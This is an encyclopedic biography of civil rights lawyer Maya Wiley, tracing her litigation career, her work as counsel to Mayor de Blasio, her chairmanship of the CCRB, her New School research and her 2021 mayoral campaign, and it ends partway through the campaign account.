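# Maya Wiley: career from civil rights lawyer to head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights

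## Education, litigation and the Center for Social Inclusion, 1986 to 2013

Maya Wiley (born 1964) is an American civil rights lawyer. Since May 2022 she has led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that coordinates civil rights lobbying in Washington and has over 240 member organisations. She earned her law degree in 1989 and clerked for a federal judge until about 1991. She then worked as a litigator at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in about 1991 and 1992, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF) from 1992 to 1994, and the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan from about 1994 to 1997. After that she worked for the Open Society Institute, the foundation of the financier George Soros, and from 2002 to 2014 she ran the Center for Social Inclusion, a policy organisation. In February 2014 she became Counsel to the Mayor, the chief legal officer inside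 New York's City Hall, under Bill de Blasio. She left in July 2016 for a professorship at the New School, a university in Manhattan, and until August 2017 she also chaired the Civilian Complaint Review Board, the city agency that investigates complaints against police officers. She became a legal analyst for MSNBC in 2018 and came third in the 2021 Democratic primary for mayor.

Her father, George Wiley, was an organic chemist who left the faculty of Syracuse University for the civil rights movement. He founded the National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement of poor women on public assistance who campaigned for an adequate income. Some of these women met in the family's house in Washington and talked about their arrests and their humiliation in court. Maya Wiley told Diverse, a higher-education magazine, that listening to them gave her her first ambition, to be a judge.

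### Education and the order of her early posts

At Dartmouth College, where she took her degree in psychology in 1986, Wiley worked on the student campaign for divestment from apartheid South Africa. Law did not appeal to her at first. Every Black student she knew wanted to go to law school or medical school, she told Diverse, and she thought somebody should do something else. The divestment campaign changed her mind. So did a course called Psychology and the Law, according to CityLand's *Maya Wiley*, a profile from her first months at City Hall. She chose Columbia Law School largely for Jack Greenberg, its vice dean, who had succeeded Thurgood Marshall as head of LDF. That was where she already hoped to work. (LDF is a civil rights law organisation and, despite its name, separate from the NAACP.)

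Official biographies list her next jobs without dates and not always in order, but two accounts help date most of them. *Maya Wiley ’86*, a 2016 interview in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, gives the years for LDF (1992 to 1994), Open Society (1997 to 1999) and the Center (2002 to 2014). CityLand gives the order and most of the lengths: two years as clerk to Judge James T. Giles of the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, an ACLU fellowship, two years at LDF, three in the US Attorney's Office and three at Open Society. A clerkship starting in 1989 would have ended in 1991, leaving a year for the ACLU fellowship before LDF, and the US Attorney's Office would fill the gap from 1994 to 1997. These dates are inferred but unlikely to be far off. Neither account covers 2000 or 2001.

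Wiley also describes much of this period in her memoir, *Remember, You Are a Wiley* (2024). The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (2024) read it as a homage to her parents and a candid self-portrait. Such a book is good evidence of how she understood her work, but weaker evidence of its results. The court papers are a better source on her litigation, and those from one case survive almost complete.

### The St. Luke's hospital case

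At the ACLU, Wiley had worked under John Powell on race and poverty cases, including some about school quality. At LDF she joined the Poverty and Justice Program, where she worked on discrimination in employment and health care and lobbied Congress on health care reform. Her best-documented case concerned a hospital on the edge of Harlem.

St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center had two sites in Manhattan, St. Luke's on West 114th Street and Roosevelt on West 59th. A $467 million building plan called for moving all inpatient beds for childbirth, newborn intensive care and children to Roosevelt, and cutting more than 200 general beds at St. Luke's. On December 11, 1992, lawyers from LDF and the Puerto Rican Legal Defense and Education Fund sued the hospital and the state health department in federal court. They represented two Harlem mothers, their children, and six churches and religious groups.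 One of the children, a seven-year-old with severe epilepsy, had gone into cardiac arrest during a seizure and relied on St. Luke's for emergency care.

Wiley was among the lawyers who signed the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Mussington v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (1992). They argued that the plan discriminated in both effect and purpose. To show the effect, they cited differences between the hospitals' patients and the areas around them. About 80% of patients at St. Luke's were Black or Latino, compared with about 40% at Roosevelt, and St. Luke's treated three to four times as many people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for the poor. In 1986 Central Harlem had 25.7 infant deaths per 1,000 live births, compared with 12.2 and 10.6 in the two districts near Roosevelt. A health planning agency had also found that Medicaid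 patients were less likely to travel for care, so many of the women who lost access to St. Luke's would go to Harlem Hospital, where newborn intensive care was already over capacity.

Purpose is harder to prove. To show it, the lawyers relied on the hospital's own market study, which recommended emphasising Roosevelt "to improve its image" with privately insured patients, who in that part of the city were disproportionately white. They added that managers had never considered consolidating at St. Luke's, although it had handled two-thirds of the hospital's maternity cases in 1982.

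The complaint had eight counts. The main federal ones rested on the Hill-Burton Act of 1946, which forbids hospitals that took federal construction money to turn away Medicaid patients, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal funds. The plaintiffs also accused the state officials who had approved the plan of violating their constitutional right to equal protection. They asked the court to forbid the removal of the beds.

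The plaintiffs never got a ruling on whether the plan was discriminatory, because Martin (1993), in *Mussington Ex Rel. Jacobs v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, dismissed the suit as filed too late. The judge held that a discrimination claim dates from the decision itself, not from when its consequences are worst. The state had cleared the hospital to proceed by August 1989, and the limit for the Title VI claim was three years, so the plaintiffs sued about four months late. Their lawyers argued that the violation continued as long as the hospital took federal money and pursued the plan. Martin rejected this, reasoning that suffering the effects of an old decision is not a new violation.

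The judge applied laches to the maternity ward claims that had no fixed time limit. Under this rule, a court may refuse an order to someone who delayed unreasonably while the other side went ahead. Nobody disputed that Harlem residents had fought the plan in public for years, but they sued only after the hospital had spent over $300 million and the buildings were nearly finished. The claim about the general beds was premature because any decision about them had been postponed until at least 1995.

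Martin's opinion named Wiley as the plaintiffs' only lawyer. On appeal her name was listed first, a position usually given to the lawyer who argues the case. In *Mussington v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (1994), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in a single paragraph, only because the claims were filed too late.

Her supporters have still given her credit for the case. Michael Blake, a former state legislator, argued in City & State's *Maya Wiley’s long crusade* (2021) that a lawyer who loses may make later action possible. That can happen, but it is hard to show here. St. Luke's did keep 22 of its 58 maternity beds and 14 of its 16 newborn intensive care beds, at least for a time, but the state health department had ordered this in July 1990, more than two years before the suit. The defendants told the court that the order came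 from community pressure, while Martin noted only that the department had given "social" rather than medical reasons. The fairest reading is probably that the neighbourhood campaign won a concession and the lawsuit added nothing visible to it. The delay in filing also reflects little on Wiley, who joined LDF only in the year the time limit ran out.

### From the government's side to South Africa

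From LDF she moved to the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, where she worked in the Civil Division. Lawyers in that division handle civil suits and do not prosecute crimes, so City & State's description of her as a former federal prosecutor is misleading.

Civil rights lawyers at LDF choose their clients and cases, often hoping for a ruling that will help people other than their clients, and they have to prove that somebody broke the law. An assistant US attorney in the Civil Division has one client, the federal government. The division also brings suits, but when someone sues a federal agency, the division's lawyers defend what the agency did, whatever they think of the policy. They routinely argue that a suit was filed too late or that the plaintiff lacks standing (a personal stake in the case), two of the points that hurt the St. Luke's plaintiffs. A typical case from those years is Judge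 Baer's *Rahman v. McElroy* (1995), in which the office represented the immigration service and the Attorney General against six people who wanted an injunction. Wiley was not among the lawyers named.

Her biographies do not name any of the cases she handled there, but she has talked about the office itself. In Bennett and Hudgins's *Maya Wiley chronicles a life of activism and fulfilling a family legacy*, a PBS interview about her memoir, Geoff Bennett noted that she had been the only Black lawyer out of 50. Wiley replied that colleagues had questioned her qualifications in a way she had not experienced before in her career, and called it "a new low".

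Wiley went to the Open Society Institute for what was meant to be six months and stayed, according to CityLand, for three years. She spent the first year working for both the general counsel's office and the foundation's US programmes, whose director she advised on race and poverty. Over the next two years she helped to develop a criminal justice initiative for the foundation's arm in South Africa, which had held its first democratic election in 1994. She still cited this work in her 2021 campaign for mayor. It shows her career moving away from the courtroom and towards designing programmes, but the published accounts do not describe what the initiative paid for or whether it worked.

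### The Center for Social Inclusion

Wiley co-founded the Center for Social Inclusion with Jocelyn Sargent. It opened in 2002, in the aftermath of the attacks of September 11, 2001. City & State interviewed Sargent, and InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, identifies her as a political scientist and traces the Center's seed money to Open Society, Wiley's previous employer. The biography that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights issued when it hired Wiley in 2022 uses the word "co-founded". Other sources often present her as the sole founder, including HuffPost's *Maya Wiley*, a contributor's biography from her years at the Center. Wiley herself used the word "founded" in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *I'll Take the Body Blows*, an interview from her mayoral campaign. The confusion is understandable, since she was the Center's president for twelve years and its public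 face.

The center's stated purpose was to dismantle structural racism, meaning racial disadvantage that arises from the way institutions and policies work together, whether or not anyone intends it. In the hospital case, Wiley and her colleagues had to tie the harm to one decision by one set of managers, and they lost because the deadline for challenging that decision had passed. A structural account of the same events would start with earlier causes. Hospitals depend on privately insured patients, who live mostly in richer and whiter districts, and doctors open offices near them. Of the 990 doctors with admitting rights at St. Luke's-Roosevelt, 11 had an office in central Harlem. A manager with no racial motive might therefore have moved the maternity ward downtown. No filing deadline applies to this kind of analysis, but there is also no defendant whom a judge could order to fix the problem,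 so its proponents have to persuade legislators and officials.

Broadband, one of the Center's subjects, illustrates its reasoning. Companies build fast networks where they expect enough households to pay, so poor districts tend to get worse service, and many of those districts are Black or Latino because of housing policies that predate the internet. Schools put assignments online, and small businesses come to need a connection to operate. Each of these choices makes sense on its own, but together they leave children and parents without a connection behind. Wiley stressed the effects of lacking access when she spoke to CityLand in 2014, saying that at least a third of New Yorkers had no high-speed access and that almost no social outcome was possible without it. In an article for The Nation, she proposed that the city build more community broadband.

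Many of the Center's allies thought a programme for poor households would reach the same people as one that explicitly addressed race. Dennis Chin, who joined the staff in 2011, told City & State that advocacy groups at the time "just wanted to talk about class". Wiley's answer was that race had helped to decide where public investment went. Public transport is weak in many American cities, she said in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, "usually because communities of color were there". If that is right, a policy that looks only at income will miss part of the cause. But she did not support the claim in the interview, and it would need testing city by city.

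The Center had its roots in New York City. As its national work grew, it took on racial inequality in the South and issues such as transport, food, energy and broadband. Sargent described its role as connecting grassroots organisers with policymakers and national groups. The profiles of Wiley do not give its budget or staff size. City & State, in the most careful independent account, could not identify a concrete victory or a specific policy that the Center had helped to put in place. Former staff credit Wiley with a shift among policy groups towards talking openly about race. They were there and may well be right, but they are also her friends and colleagues, and many other people were pushing for the same change in those years. An anonymous police reform advocate told the magazine that Wiley came to police reform from a "grasstops" position, close to elites and far from neighbourhood organisers.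 Sargent disputed this and said she had watched Wiley bring community groups into meetings where officials made policy.

Wiley's own recollection suggests the same weakness the magazine found. When de Blasio later asked her to bring broadband to low-income neighbourhoods, she was alarmed. "I said we needed it. I didn't know how to get it," she recalled on a podcast that The City, a New York news site, quoted during her mayoral campaign. The Center had been best at explaining why a policy mattered. In 2017, three years after she left, it merged with Race Forward, a larger racial justice organisation.

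Wiley's standing rose faster than the Center's. She began to appear on MSNBC as a guest expert on racial justice, and in 2013 the press mentioned her as a possible president of the NAACP, a post that went to Cornell William Brooks. The article in The Nation had caught de Blasio's attention and led him to hire her.

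## Mayor's counsel and chair of the police oversight board, 2014 to 2017

De Blasio appointed Wiley Counsel to the Mayor in February 2014. She gave the fullest description of the job in *Affidavit of Maya Wiley, Esq* (2021), sworn that October for a case that Gwen Carr and others had brought against de Blasio. Carr's son, Eric Garner, had died in July 2014 after a police officer held him in a chokehold. Wiley explained in the affidavit that she advised the mayor on running the city and on his policy agenda. The Corporation Counsel, then Zachary Carter, headed the city's separate Law Department. Wiley also directed the city's programme for businesses owned by women and minorities, which tries to win them more city contracts, and oversaw the Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's discrimination law. She was also the mayor's liaison to the committee that screens candidates for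 judgeships.

People who had worked with her at City Hall generally described her to Gotham Gazette, a local politics site, as committed and productive, though two called her slow to get things done. She advised de Blasio on asking organisations with business before the city for donations, a practice that damaged him politically.

Broadband was the part of the job closest to Wiley's earlier work. As a candidate in 2021, she often told voters how much she had achieved on it in a short time. But The City reported that in 2021, with the pandemic keeping much of work and school online, the administration was still struggling to bring broadband to low-income neighbourhoods. Wiley had left almost five years earlier, so the failure was not hers alone, but she had not left behind a programme that solved the problem.

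### The "agents of the city"

Her best-known legal argument as counsel failed in court. In February 2015 Grace Rauh, a reporter at the cable station NY1, requested correspondence between Jonathan Rosen and de Blasio and his senior aides from the mayor's first year. Rosen, a co-founder of the public relations firm BerlinRosen, had advised de Blasio's campaign and continued to advise him in office without pay from the city. Yoav Gonen of the New York Post made a broader request that April. Both filed under the state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), which presumes government records are open unless a listed exemption applies. City Hall released some emails and withheld others under the exemption for communications within and between agencies, which lets officials exchange frank advice before making decisions.

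Other officials signed the refusals. Kiren Gopal, Special Advisor to the Counsel, wrote the first reply to Rauh, and Henry Berger rejected her appeal on May 13, 2016. Wiley defended the policy to reporters that month. She said that FOIL exempts communications between the city and "its agents", and that people who are not city employees sometimes act as its agents, according to DNAinfo (2016). She named five such people: Rosen, three other political consultants (Nicholas Baldick, Bill Hyers and John Del Cecato) and Patrick Gaspard, the US ambassador to South Africa. She said their messages were exempt when "related solely to City business and not on behalf of any client".

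She called the designation "very narrow". Citizens Union (2016), a government reform group, quoted the remark in a letter asking the city's Conflicts of Interest Board whether any such category existed. In September, de Blasio said his Counsel's office had given him the guidance "very early on" (DNAinfo, 2016). The argument therefore came from Wiley, or at least from her office, regardless of who signed the letters.

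City Hall's argument had some logic. When an agency hires an outside engineer, New York courts treat the engineer's report as internal because the engineer is doing the work of staff. City Hall wanted the same treatment for emails in which an unpaid adviser served only the city. Robert Freeman, who ran the state's Committee on Open Government, objected in Gotham Gazette's *Should De Blasio’s ‘Agents of the City’ Be Required to File Disclosure* that the exemption for internal records covers only consultants whom an agency has retained. Three of the five advisers also had clients with city business.

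City Hall had lost on nearly the same point in 2012, when an appeals court refused to broaden the phrase Wiley's office was now relying on. Under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, the city had tried to withhold emails with Cathie Black, his candidate for schools chancellor. The court ruled that Black "was not an agent of the City" because the city had not yet retained her.

NY1 and the Post sued in September 2016, two months after Wiley had left City Hall. In November the mayor's office handed over about 1,500 more pages, and in December de Blasio said it would stop claiming the exemption for future emails with unpaid advisers. It still withheld some of Rosen's emails. In March 2017, in *Matter of Rauh v de Blasio*, the trial judge ordered the release of all the remaining emails (Lobis, 2017). She found that neither the mayor nor any agency had formally retained Rosen, and that he represented private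 clients, including property developers, whose interests might differ from the city's. City Hall argued that the withheld emails did not concern those clients, but Lobis found that the conflict remained because Rosen still had the clients when he gave the advice. She also awarded the news organisations their legal fees, having found that City Hall "did not have a reasonable basis" for its position.

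All five appeal judges agreed on May 1, 2018. City lawyers had argued that the court should look at what an adviser does rather than who pays him. BerlinRosen was paid by the Campaign for One New York, a nonprofit that de Blasio's campaign had created to promote his agenda, but a private organisation is not an agency. Writing for the court, Singh (2018) called the city's argument "without merit". He added that the 1,500 pages included exchanges between de Blasio and Rosen about issues important to Rosen's private clients. Those emails failed the test Wiley had set out in May 2016, yet City Hall was withholding them at the time. It is unclear whether she had read them.

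### How a complaint moves through the CCRB

In July 2016 de Blasio appointed Wiley to chair the Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB). WNYC's *NYPD Watchdog Gets A New Handler* (2016) gave her start date as July 18, the day after the second anniversary of Garner's death.

The CCRB takes complaints of excessive or unnecessary force, abuse of authority, discourtesy and offensive language. Its investigators gather statements and video. If the board finds that misconduct more likely than not occurred, it calls the allegation substantiated and recommends discipline. In less serious cases this may be instruction, training or a penalty from the officer's commander. In serious cases the board recommends Charges and Specifications, which are formal charges that can lead to the officer's dismissal. The CCRB's lawyers then prosecute the officer in the police department's trial room, before a judge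 who works for the department. Only the department can serve the charges that start the case, and under a 2012 agreement the police commissioner can take a prosecution away from the CCRB.

The commissioner also makes the final decision on discipline, because the CCRB and the trial judge can only recommend it. The CCRB's *Public Meeting* (2017), the transcript of Wiley's last meeting as chair, reports that in July 2017 the judges found four of seven officers guilty after trial, and the commissioner reversed one of those verdicts. The department still made the final decision on discipline in May 2026, as French (2026) described in *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight*.

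Of the cases the agency closed in July 2017, it had to abandon 67% without a finding, usually because it could not get a statement from the complainant. Defence lawyers often advise clients who face criminal charges not to talk to investigators. Wiley raised the number herself at the meeting and called it "very high still".

When the board did find misconduct, it had become more lenient. It recommended charges in about 70% of these cases in 2012, 12% in 2016 and 11% in 2017, according to The New York Times' *Maya Wiley Takes Credit for Daniel Pantaleo’s Firing. Is That Justified?* (2021). Instruction and training rose from 5% of recommendations in 2012 to 44% in 2016. Most of the change came before Wiley became chair. Board leaders said they hoped the department would impose discipline more often if the board recommended lighter penalties, and Wiley pointed out that the board had gained a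 wider range of penalties to choose from.

The department imposed discipline in 91% of the less serious cases in 2016, up from 74% in 2014, but the rate fell back to 74% in the first seven months of 2017, by which time the board was gaining little from its leniency.

### The Taser report

Early in 2016, before Wiley arrived, CCRB staff drafted a report on about 150 complaints involving Tasers. ProPublica later obtained the draft. In nearly a third of the cases officers had tased people already in custody, and almost all the people they tased were unarmed. The staff recommended that "the NYPD should prohibit the Tasing of handcuffed persons". When the agency sent the draft to City Hall that March, officials there "were upset right away", according to its main author, Janos Marton, and shelved it. Wiley was still the mayor's counsel, though ProPublica did not connect her with that decision.

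The CCRB published the report under her chairmanship on a Sunday in late October, without a press release. The published version replaced the ban with an instruction to "track whether officers are tasing handcuffed persons", and explained that force may be appropriate against someone who is fleeing or kicking violently. The board added that this exception should apply only where somebody was at physical risk and the danger to the arrested person was minimal.

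Wiley accepted "full responsibility" for the delay and said she stood by the report, arguing that it covered too few cases to support the original conclusions. Skadden Fellowships (2016), whose programme had once funded her, noted that she promised further reports as more data came in. Her argument works for some of the draft, since 150 complaints are too few to establish much about how often officers misuse Tasers across a force of 36,000. But a larger sample would not settle whether to ban tasing handcuffed people, which depends mainly on whether the practice is acceptable.

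Former staff told City Limits, a local news site, that they did not know how involved Wiley had been in the rewriting. She did continue an older practice of sending reports to City Hall and the police for comment before publication. The CCRB defended this as a way to check accuracy.

### Mina Malik and the question of City Hall's influence

The executive director, Mina Malik, ran the agency's staff. She had filed a lawsuit alleging that the previous chair, Richard Emery, made sexist remarks, and he resigned shortly afterward. He denied making the remarks, and the suit was later dropped. Several former employees called Malik's management vindictive and abusive, which she denied.

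Wiley met individually with unhappy staff and created a new post, Senior Adviser and Secretary to the Board. She wanted it to go to her former chief of staff at City Hall, who had missed the application deadline. In late September 2016 Malik warned board members in writing that the hiring "could compromise the integrity of our agency", because it would give Wiley's former aide day-to-day control. Wiley and two other board members formed a subcommittee to choose the candidate, and the aide got the job. Malik left in November to teach at Harvard Law School. Some former staff think she left because of the new post, but Malik told City Limits that Harvard's offer was too good to refuse.

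The hiring looks irregular even if Malik was as difficult as her critics say, but it is weaker evidence that the mayor was running the CCRB through Wiley. In March 2017 an employee told city investigators that Wiley and her senior aides were taking direction from the mayor's office and improperly sharing press inquiries and requests for records. The investigators looked into the claim but could not confirm it. Former staff told City Limits that she still seemed aligned with de Blasio, but they could not name a case in which he had influenced her.

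### The Pantaleo case

Wiley's strongest claim as chair concerns Daniel Pantaleo, the officer who held Garner in the chokehold. The CCRB began to investigate under Emery, a civil rights lawyer whom de Blasio had announced as chair on the day Garner died. In January 2015, after a grand jury had declined to indict Pantaleo, the Justice Department asked the agency to hold off while it considered federal charges. Emery tried to get around this by asking a court for the grand jury's minutes. The judge refused, and the city's lawyers stopped Emery from appealing.

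City Hall's policy in those years was to defer to prosecutors. Carter defended it by arguing that testimony at a police department trial might damage a criminal case. Wiley, then the mayor's counsel, has declined to say whether she urged faster action, citing attorney-client privilege. Two people who attended de Blasio's meetings on the case told the Times that they could not remember her doing so, although she might have spoken to him privately.

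As chair, Wiley took a different position. She swore in her affidavit that after Donald Trump became president in January 2017, she thought a federal prosecution was unlikely and saw no risk of interfering with one. The board conducted an unannounced review of the evidence, substantiated the complaint and recommended charges.

The board probably voted in private while Wiley was still chair, although City Limits dated the vote to a week after she resigned. Her resignation took effect on August 31, 2017, and by September 8 the police officers' union, PBA (2017), was complaining that someone had leaked the decision. A vote between those dates was barely possible, but City Limits also called it her last act at the agency, which contradicts its own date. Wiley swore that the CCRB "stood ready to prosecute the case before I departed". City Limits may have mistaken the date of the leak for the date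 of the vote.

The case did not advance for most of the next year. A police spokesman said the department was waiting for the Justice Department, CBS News reported in *Complaint Board Says NYPD Should Discipline Cop In Eric Garner Chokehold*. The police did not let the charges go ahead until July 2018. CCRB lawyers tried the case in May and June 2019 under a later chair, Frederick Davie, who recounted its history at the CCRB's *Public Meeting* (2019). The judge found Pantaleo guilty of using a banned chokehold but not of intentionally restricting Garner's breathing, according to CNN (2019). Commissioner James O'Neill fired him on August 19, 2019, as Hays and Sisak reported in *Why NYPD Fired Officer 5 Years After Eric Garner’s Chokehold Death* (2019). It was the only dismissal in about a decade to result from a CCRB investigation, according to Amsterdam News' *Arva Rice bows out as CCRB interim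 chair* (2024).

Wiley's campaign emphasized this result, and the Times asked people involved whether she deserved the credit. Malik said she did not, because the investigation, findings and recommendations predated her. John Siegal, a board member, had called Wiley when O'Neill ratified the judge's decision and told her she was the one official in America who had used her position to move the case. Malik is probably right about the staff's work, but staff cannot substantiate a complaint, and the board had not done so when Emery left. Wiley got the board's vote while the federal investigation was still open, and without that vote there would have been no CCRB prosecution. She did not start or win the case, and she could not make the police serve the charges.

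Her criticism of de Blasio is harder to accept. She said in 2021 that with her as mayor, Pantaleo "would have already been off the force", but she also told the Times that in a similar case she would first defer to President Biden's Justice Department. The two statements are compatible if deferring makes sense only while federal prosecutors seem likely to act, but that was more or less de Blasio's reasoning under President Obama.

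### Performance figures and resignation

In March 2017 Wiley testified to the City Council about the agency's performance. Her prepared statement, *Testimony of Maya Wiley, Chair of the Civilian Complaint Review Board* (2017), put the average full investigation at 140 days in 2016, down from 224 in 2015. It called this a 60% decrease, but the correct figure is 37.5%. The difference of 84 days is 60% of 140, so someone probably divided by the 2016 figure instead of the 2015 one. Wiley attributed the improvement to better police cooperation, more video and new procedures dating from after March 2015. Of these, at least the new procedures were in place well before she became chair.

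Investigations then slowed. At Wiley's last meeting, the executive director reported that they had averaged 168 days so far in 2017, compared with 223 in 2015, but left out 2016, when they were faster. That October, the CCRB (2017) reported averages of 219 days in 2015, 132 in 2016 and 161 in 2017, excluding reopened cases and those on hold for prosecutors.

The outreach figures are correct but are weaker evidence of Wiley's influence than the agency implied. Staff gave 977 public presentations in 2016, up 259% from 272 the year before. When it announced her departure, the CCRB (2017) credited all 977 to the time "while she chaired" the board, although she had chaired it for less than half of that year.

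In the same announcement, de Blasio praised "a new era of openness". Christopher Dunn of the New York Civil Liberties Union, who had attended board meetings for 16 years, had written to Wiley in February that the board "has ceased to engage in any meaningful public business". In *CPR Responds to CCRB Chair Stepping Down*, Communities United for Police Reform thanked her for her service but blamed the police department's secrecy and resistance to discipline for falling public confidence in the agency.

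Wiley said she was leaving because she no longer had enough time alongside her work at the New School. Four former employees told City Limits that she had left no time for a handover, and one recalled that she came in and said it was her last day. Some also doubted her reason, because she had held the university job throughout. Wiley told City Limits in June 2021 that she had given some notice but could not remember how much. She described the chair as a volunteer who "basically" runs the agency, and the work as close to full-time. A former employee replied that the executive staff run it.

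According to city records, she received $4,498 for eight months in 2017, equal to 13 hours at her rate of $346. Her pay doesn't establish how much she worked, because the CCRB pays its members by the session. The August 31 announcement included prepared statements from de Blasio, Wiley and her temporary successor, Deborah Archer, so a few people must have known beforehand, even if the staff did not.

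## The New School, television and the 2021 campaign for mayor

Wiley started two jobs at the New School on July 18, 2016, the same day she took over as chair of the CCRB. The New School's president, David Van Zandt, announced that as Henry Cohen Professor of Urban Policy and Management, she would teach at the Milano School, the university's school of public policy, and organise discussions among officials, businesses and nonprofits. As senior vice president for social justice, she would work out what the university needed to do about equity and develop a framework for it.

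When a student reporter visited Wiley's office that October, the question "What is social justice?" was written at the top of her whiteboard, according to The New School Free Press' *Meet The University's New Senior Vice President For Social Justice, Maya Wiley*. Wiley did not want a single definition, because designers and human rights scholars would approach the work differently. She hoped the university could agree on some principles, but was "still not sure" how to get there. She was still senior vice president in August 2019 and left the post before the mayoral race, according to her publisher's biography.

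### The Digital Equity Laboratory

In spring 2017 Wiley started a graduate course on digital equity, meaning fair access to broadband, devices and the skills to use them. The New School's *Advocate For Digital Equality* describes the three projects her students chose. One team worked on wireless networks in public housing, another on giving residents of Brownsville, Brooklyn, a say in a local innovation lab, and a third on how immigrants could take part in civic life while protecting their privacy online.

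The course grew into a research centre, the Digital Equity Laboratory, in March 2018. Wiley ran it with Greta Byrum, who had worked on storm-resistant community Wi-Fi in New York. "Technology is neutral, but people are not," they said in a statement printed in Amsterdam News' *New School Launches Digital Equity Lab* (2018). Their largest project concerned a system whose design favoured some people over others, which is in tension with the claim that technology is neutral.

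The 2020 census was the first that most households would be asked to answer online. The Census Bureau planned to send paper forms to only 20% of households at the start. The rest would get one after about a month if they had not responded, and a visit from a census worker later. *Preparing for the Digital Decennial Census* (Byrum and McDermott, 2019) warned that the Bureau would count well-connected households first and might run out of time or money before it reached the others. Undercounted communities would lose political representation and a share of at least $700 billion in federal funding.

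Some of their evidence was weaker than it looked. They wrote that 35% of adults had no internet at home, but that figure probably refers to home broadband, so it would include people who could answer on a phone. They also cited a 2018 trial in Rhode Island in which 20% of Latino participants responded online, compared with 70% of all participants. They acknowledged in a footnote that the survey left out everyone who had not responded. It shows that Latino residents preferred other ways of answering, which is a good reason to offer those options, but not how many people the census would miss.

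The Census Bureau suggested that people without an internet connection answer the census at a library, on a neighbour's computer or even at a laundromat. The Laboratory hired seven digital security specialists to find out what could go wrong. They traced the data through a census kiosk, a census worker's device and a public Wi-Fi hotspot, focusing on what happens before encrypted answers go to the Bureau's servers. For example, a hotspot could leave a trail that exposed its users, and the Bureau's own security would not protect them.

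After pilot workshops across New York State, the Laboratory turned the findings into a 99-page training manual. Price (2019) announced it to librarians in *The New School's Digital Equity Lab Releases a Manual for Libraries*, and the Nebraska Library Commission shared it with libraries in Nebraska through *2020 Census Preparation Manual* (2020). But the pandemic closed many libraries in March 2020, just as the census began. Byrum and McDermott thanked Wiley for "her leadership", which suggests she directed the project more than she carried it out.

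The centre did not last long. In June 2020, The New School's *Growing Digital Equity* (2020), a case study of community-built internet in Detroit, said the Laboratory was "sunsetting its work as a university center", although some of its projects would continue.

### The fight over gifted classes

De Blasio's administration set up the School Diversity Advisory Group in June 2017 to recommend ways of integrating the city's schools. Wiley was one of three co-chairs, with José Calderón of the Hispanic Federation and Hazel Dukes of the state NAACP, though WABC's *Panel recommends eliminating gifted programs at New York City schools* called her the chair. The group's first report, in February 2019, asked the city to set diversity targets for every school. City Hall adopted 62 of the group's 67 recommendations, according to Chalkbeat's *School diversity group*.

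The second report, the School Diversity Advisory Group's *Making the Grade II* (2019), recommended phasing out the city's elementary school gifted programmes. About 2,500 children a year qualified for these separate classes through a test taken at about age four. White and Asian children filled around 80% of the places but made up only about a third of kindergartners. The group wanted the city to drop the test, admit no new cohorts and let current pupils finish. It also wanted middle schools to stop selecting pupils by grades and test scores.

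Advanced pupils would get extra work in mixed classrooms instead of attending gifted classes. The group cited studies finding that such classrooms helped weaker pupils and did not harm stronger ones. But it left the education department to design the replacement, so parents had to compare the existing programme with one that had not yet been designed.

The teachers' union had a seat on the group, but its president, Michael Mulgrew, wanted to keep the classes and end only the testing of very young children. The City Council speaker, Corey Johnson, also wanted to keep the classes. Ron Kim, a state assemblyman from Queens, told NY1 (2019) that the proposal was "pitting communities against each other". QNS's *Queens Council Members Urge de Blasio to Keep Gifted and Talented Programs* (2019) reported that fourteen Council members signed a letter defending the programmes. Jumaane Williams, the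 city's public advocate, who later endorsed Wiley for mayor, argued in *It's time to learn a lesson on school diversity* for removing the barriers to gifted education and keeping its benefits.

*New York City Will Phase Out Controversial Gifted and Talented Program* (Elsen-Rooney, 2021) reports that de Blasio waited more than two years, announced a phase-out in October 2021 with less than three months left in office, and blamed his earlier schools chancellors for the delay. By then Eric Adams was the Democratic nominee to succeed him and had promised more gifted classes. Eric Adams expanded them the following April, so the group's best-known recommendation had almost no effect on the schools. City of New York (2022) published praise for the expansion from the new Council speaker, Adrienne Adams, who had signed the 2019 letter.

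### Television

MSNBC announced Wiley as a legal analyst for the channel and NBC News on August 27, 2018. The job gave her a national audience. Accounts of when it ended conflict. One account dates her departure to January 2021, three months after she entered the mayor's race, and The New York Times was calling her a former analyst by that February. But her new employer's announcement in March 2022 again described her as an analyst.

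Such labels are poor evidence because people often keep using them after the job ends. Courthouse News' *Ranked Choice Voting Shakes Up NYC Democratic Primary* called Wiley an MSNBC analyst in June 2021, while she was waiting for the results of the mayoral primary. The evidence best supports August 2018 to January 2021 as her time in the role. She may have returned after the primary, but the 2022 description alone does not show that she did.

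### A platform of police cuts and public works

Wiley, who had never run for office, announced her candidacy on October 8, 2020. Her central promise on policing was to cut $1 billion from the police department's annual budget and spend it on other services. That was a little under a fifth of the department's operating budget. Most of that budget goes to pay, so a cut that size would have been hard to make without employing fewer people.

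She also promised a civilian police commissioner, who would have had the final say on discipline. The mayor appoints the commissioner, so she could have kept this promise without new legislation.

Her plan, New Deal New York, proposed $10 billion of capital spending, which her campaign said would create 100,000 jobs. Capital spending is money that cities generally borrow to build and repair things. This money could not have paid yearly salaries, such as those of school counsellors, so the police money mattered to the rest of her programme.

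Adams, a former police captain, made the rise in shootings his main issue. He accused Wiley of wanting to shrink the police force while Black and Latino children were being shot, and of putting slogans ahead of safety. She could answer that the money would go to preventing violence, but prevention takes time, and voters were worried about that summer. Her years with de Blasio also hurt her, according to The City's *Garcia and Wiley Concede Mayoral Contest to Adams* (2021), and her rivals could point to the "agents of the city" emails and her record at the CCRB.

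### How the left gathered behind her

The health workers' union 1199SEIU, the city's largest, endorsed Wiley on February 19, 2021, but she was still competing for left-wing voters with Scott Stringer, the city comptroller, and Dianne Morales, a former nonprofit executive. She polled at 4% in a mid-May Emerson College survey and between 6% and 11% in other polls that month.

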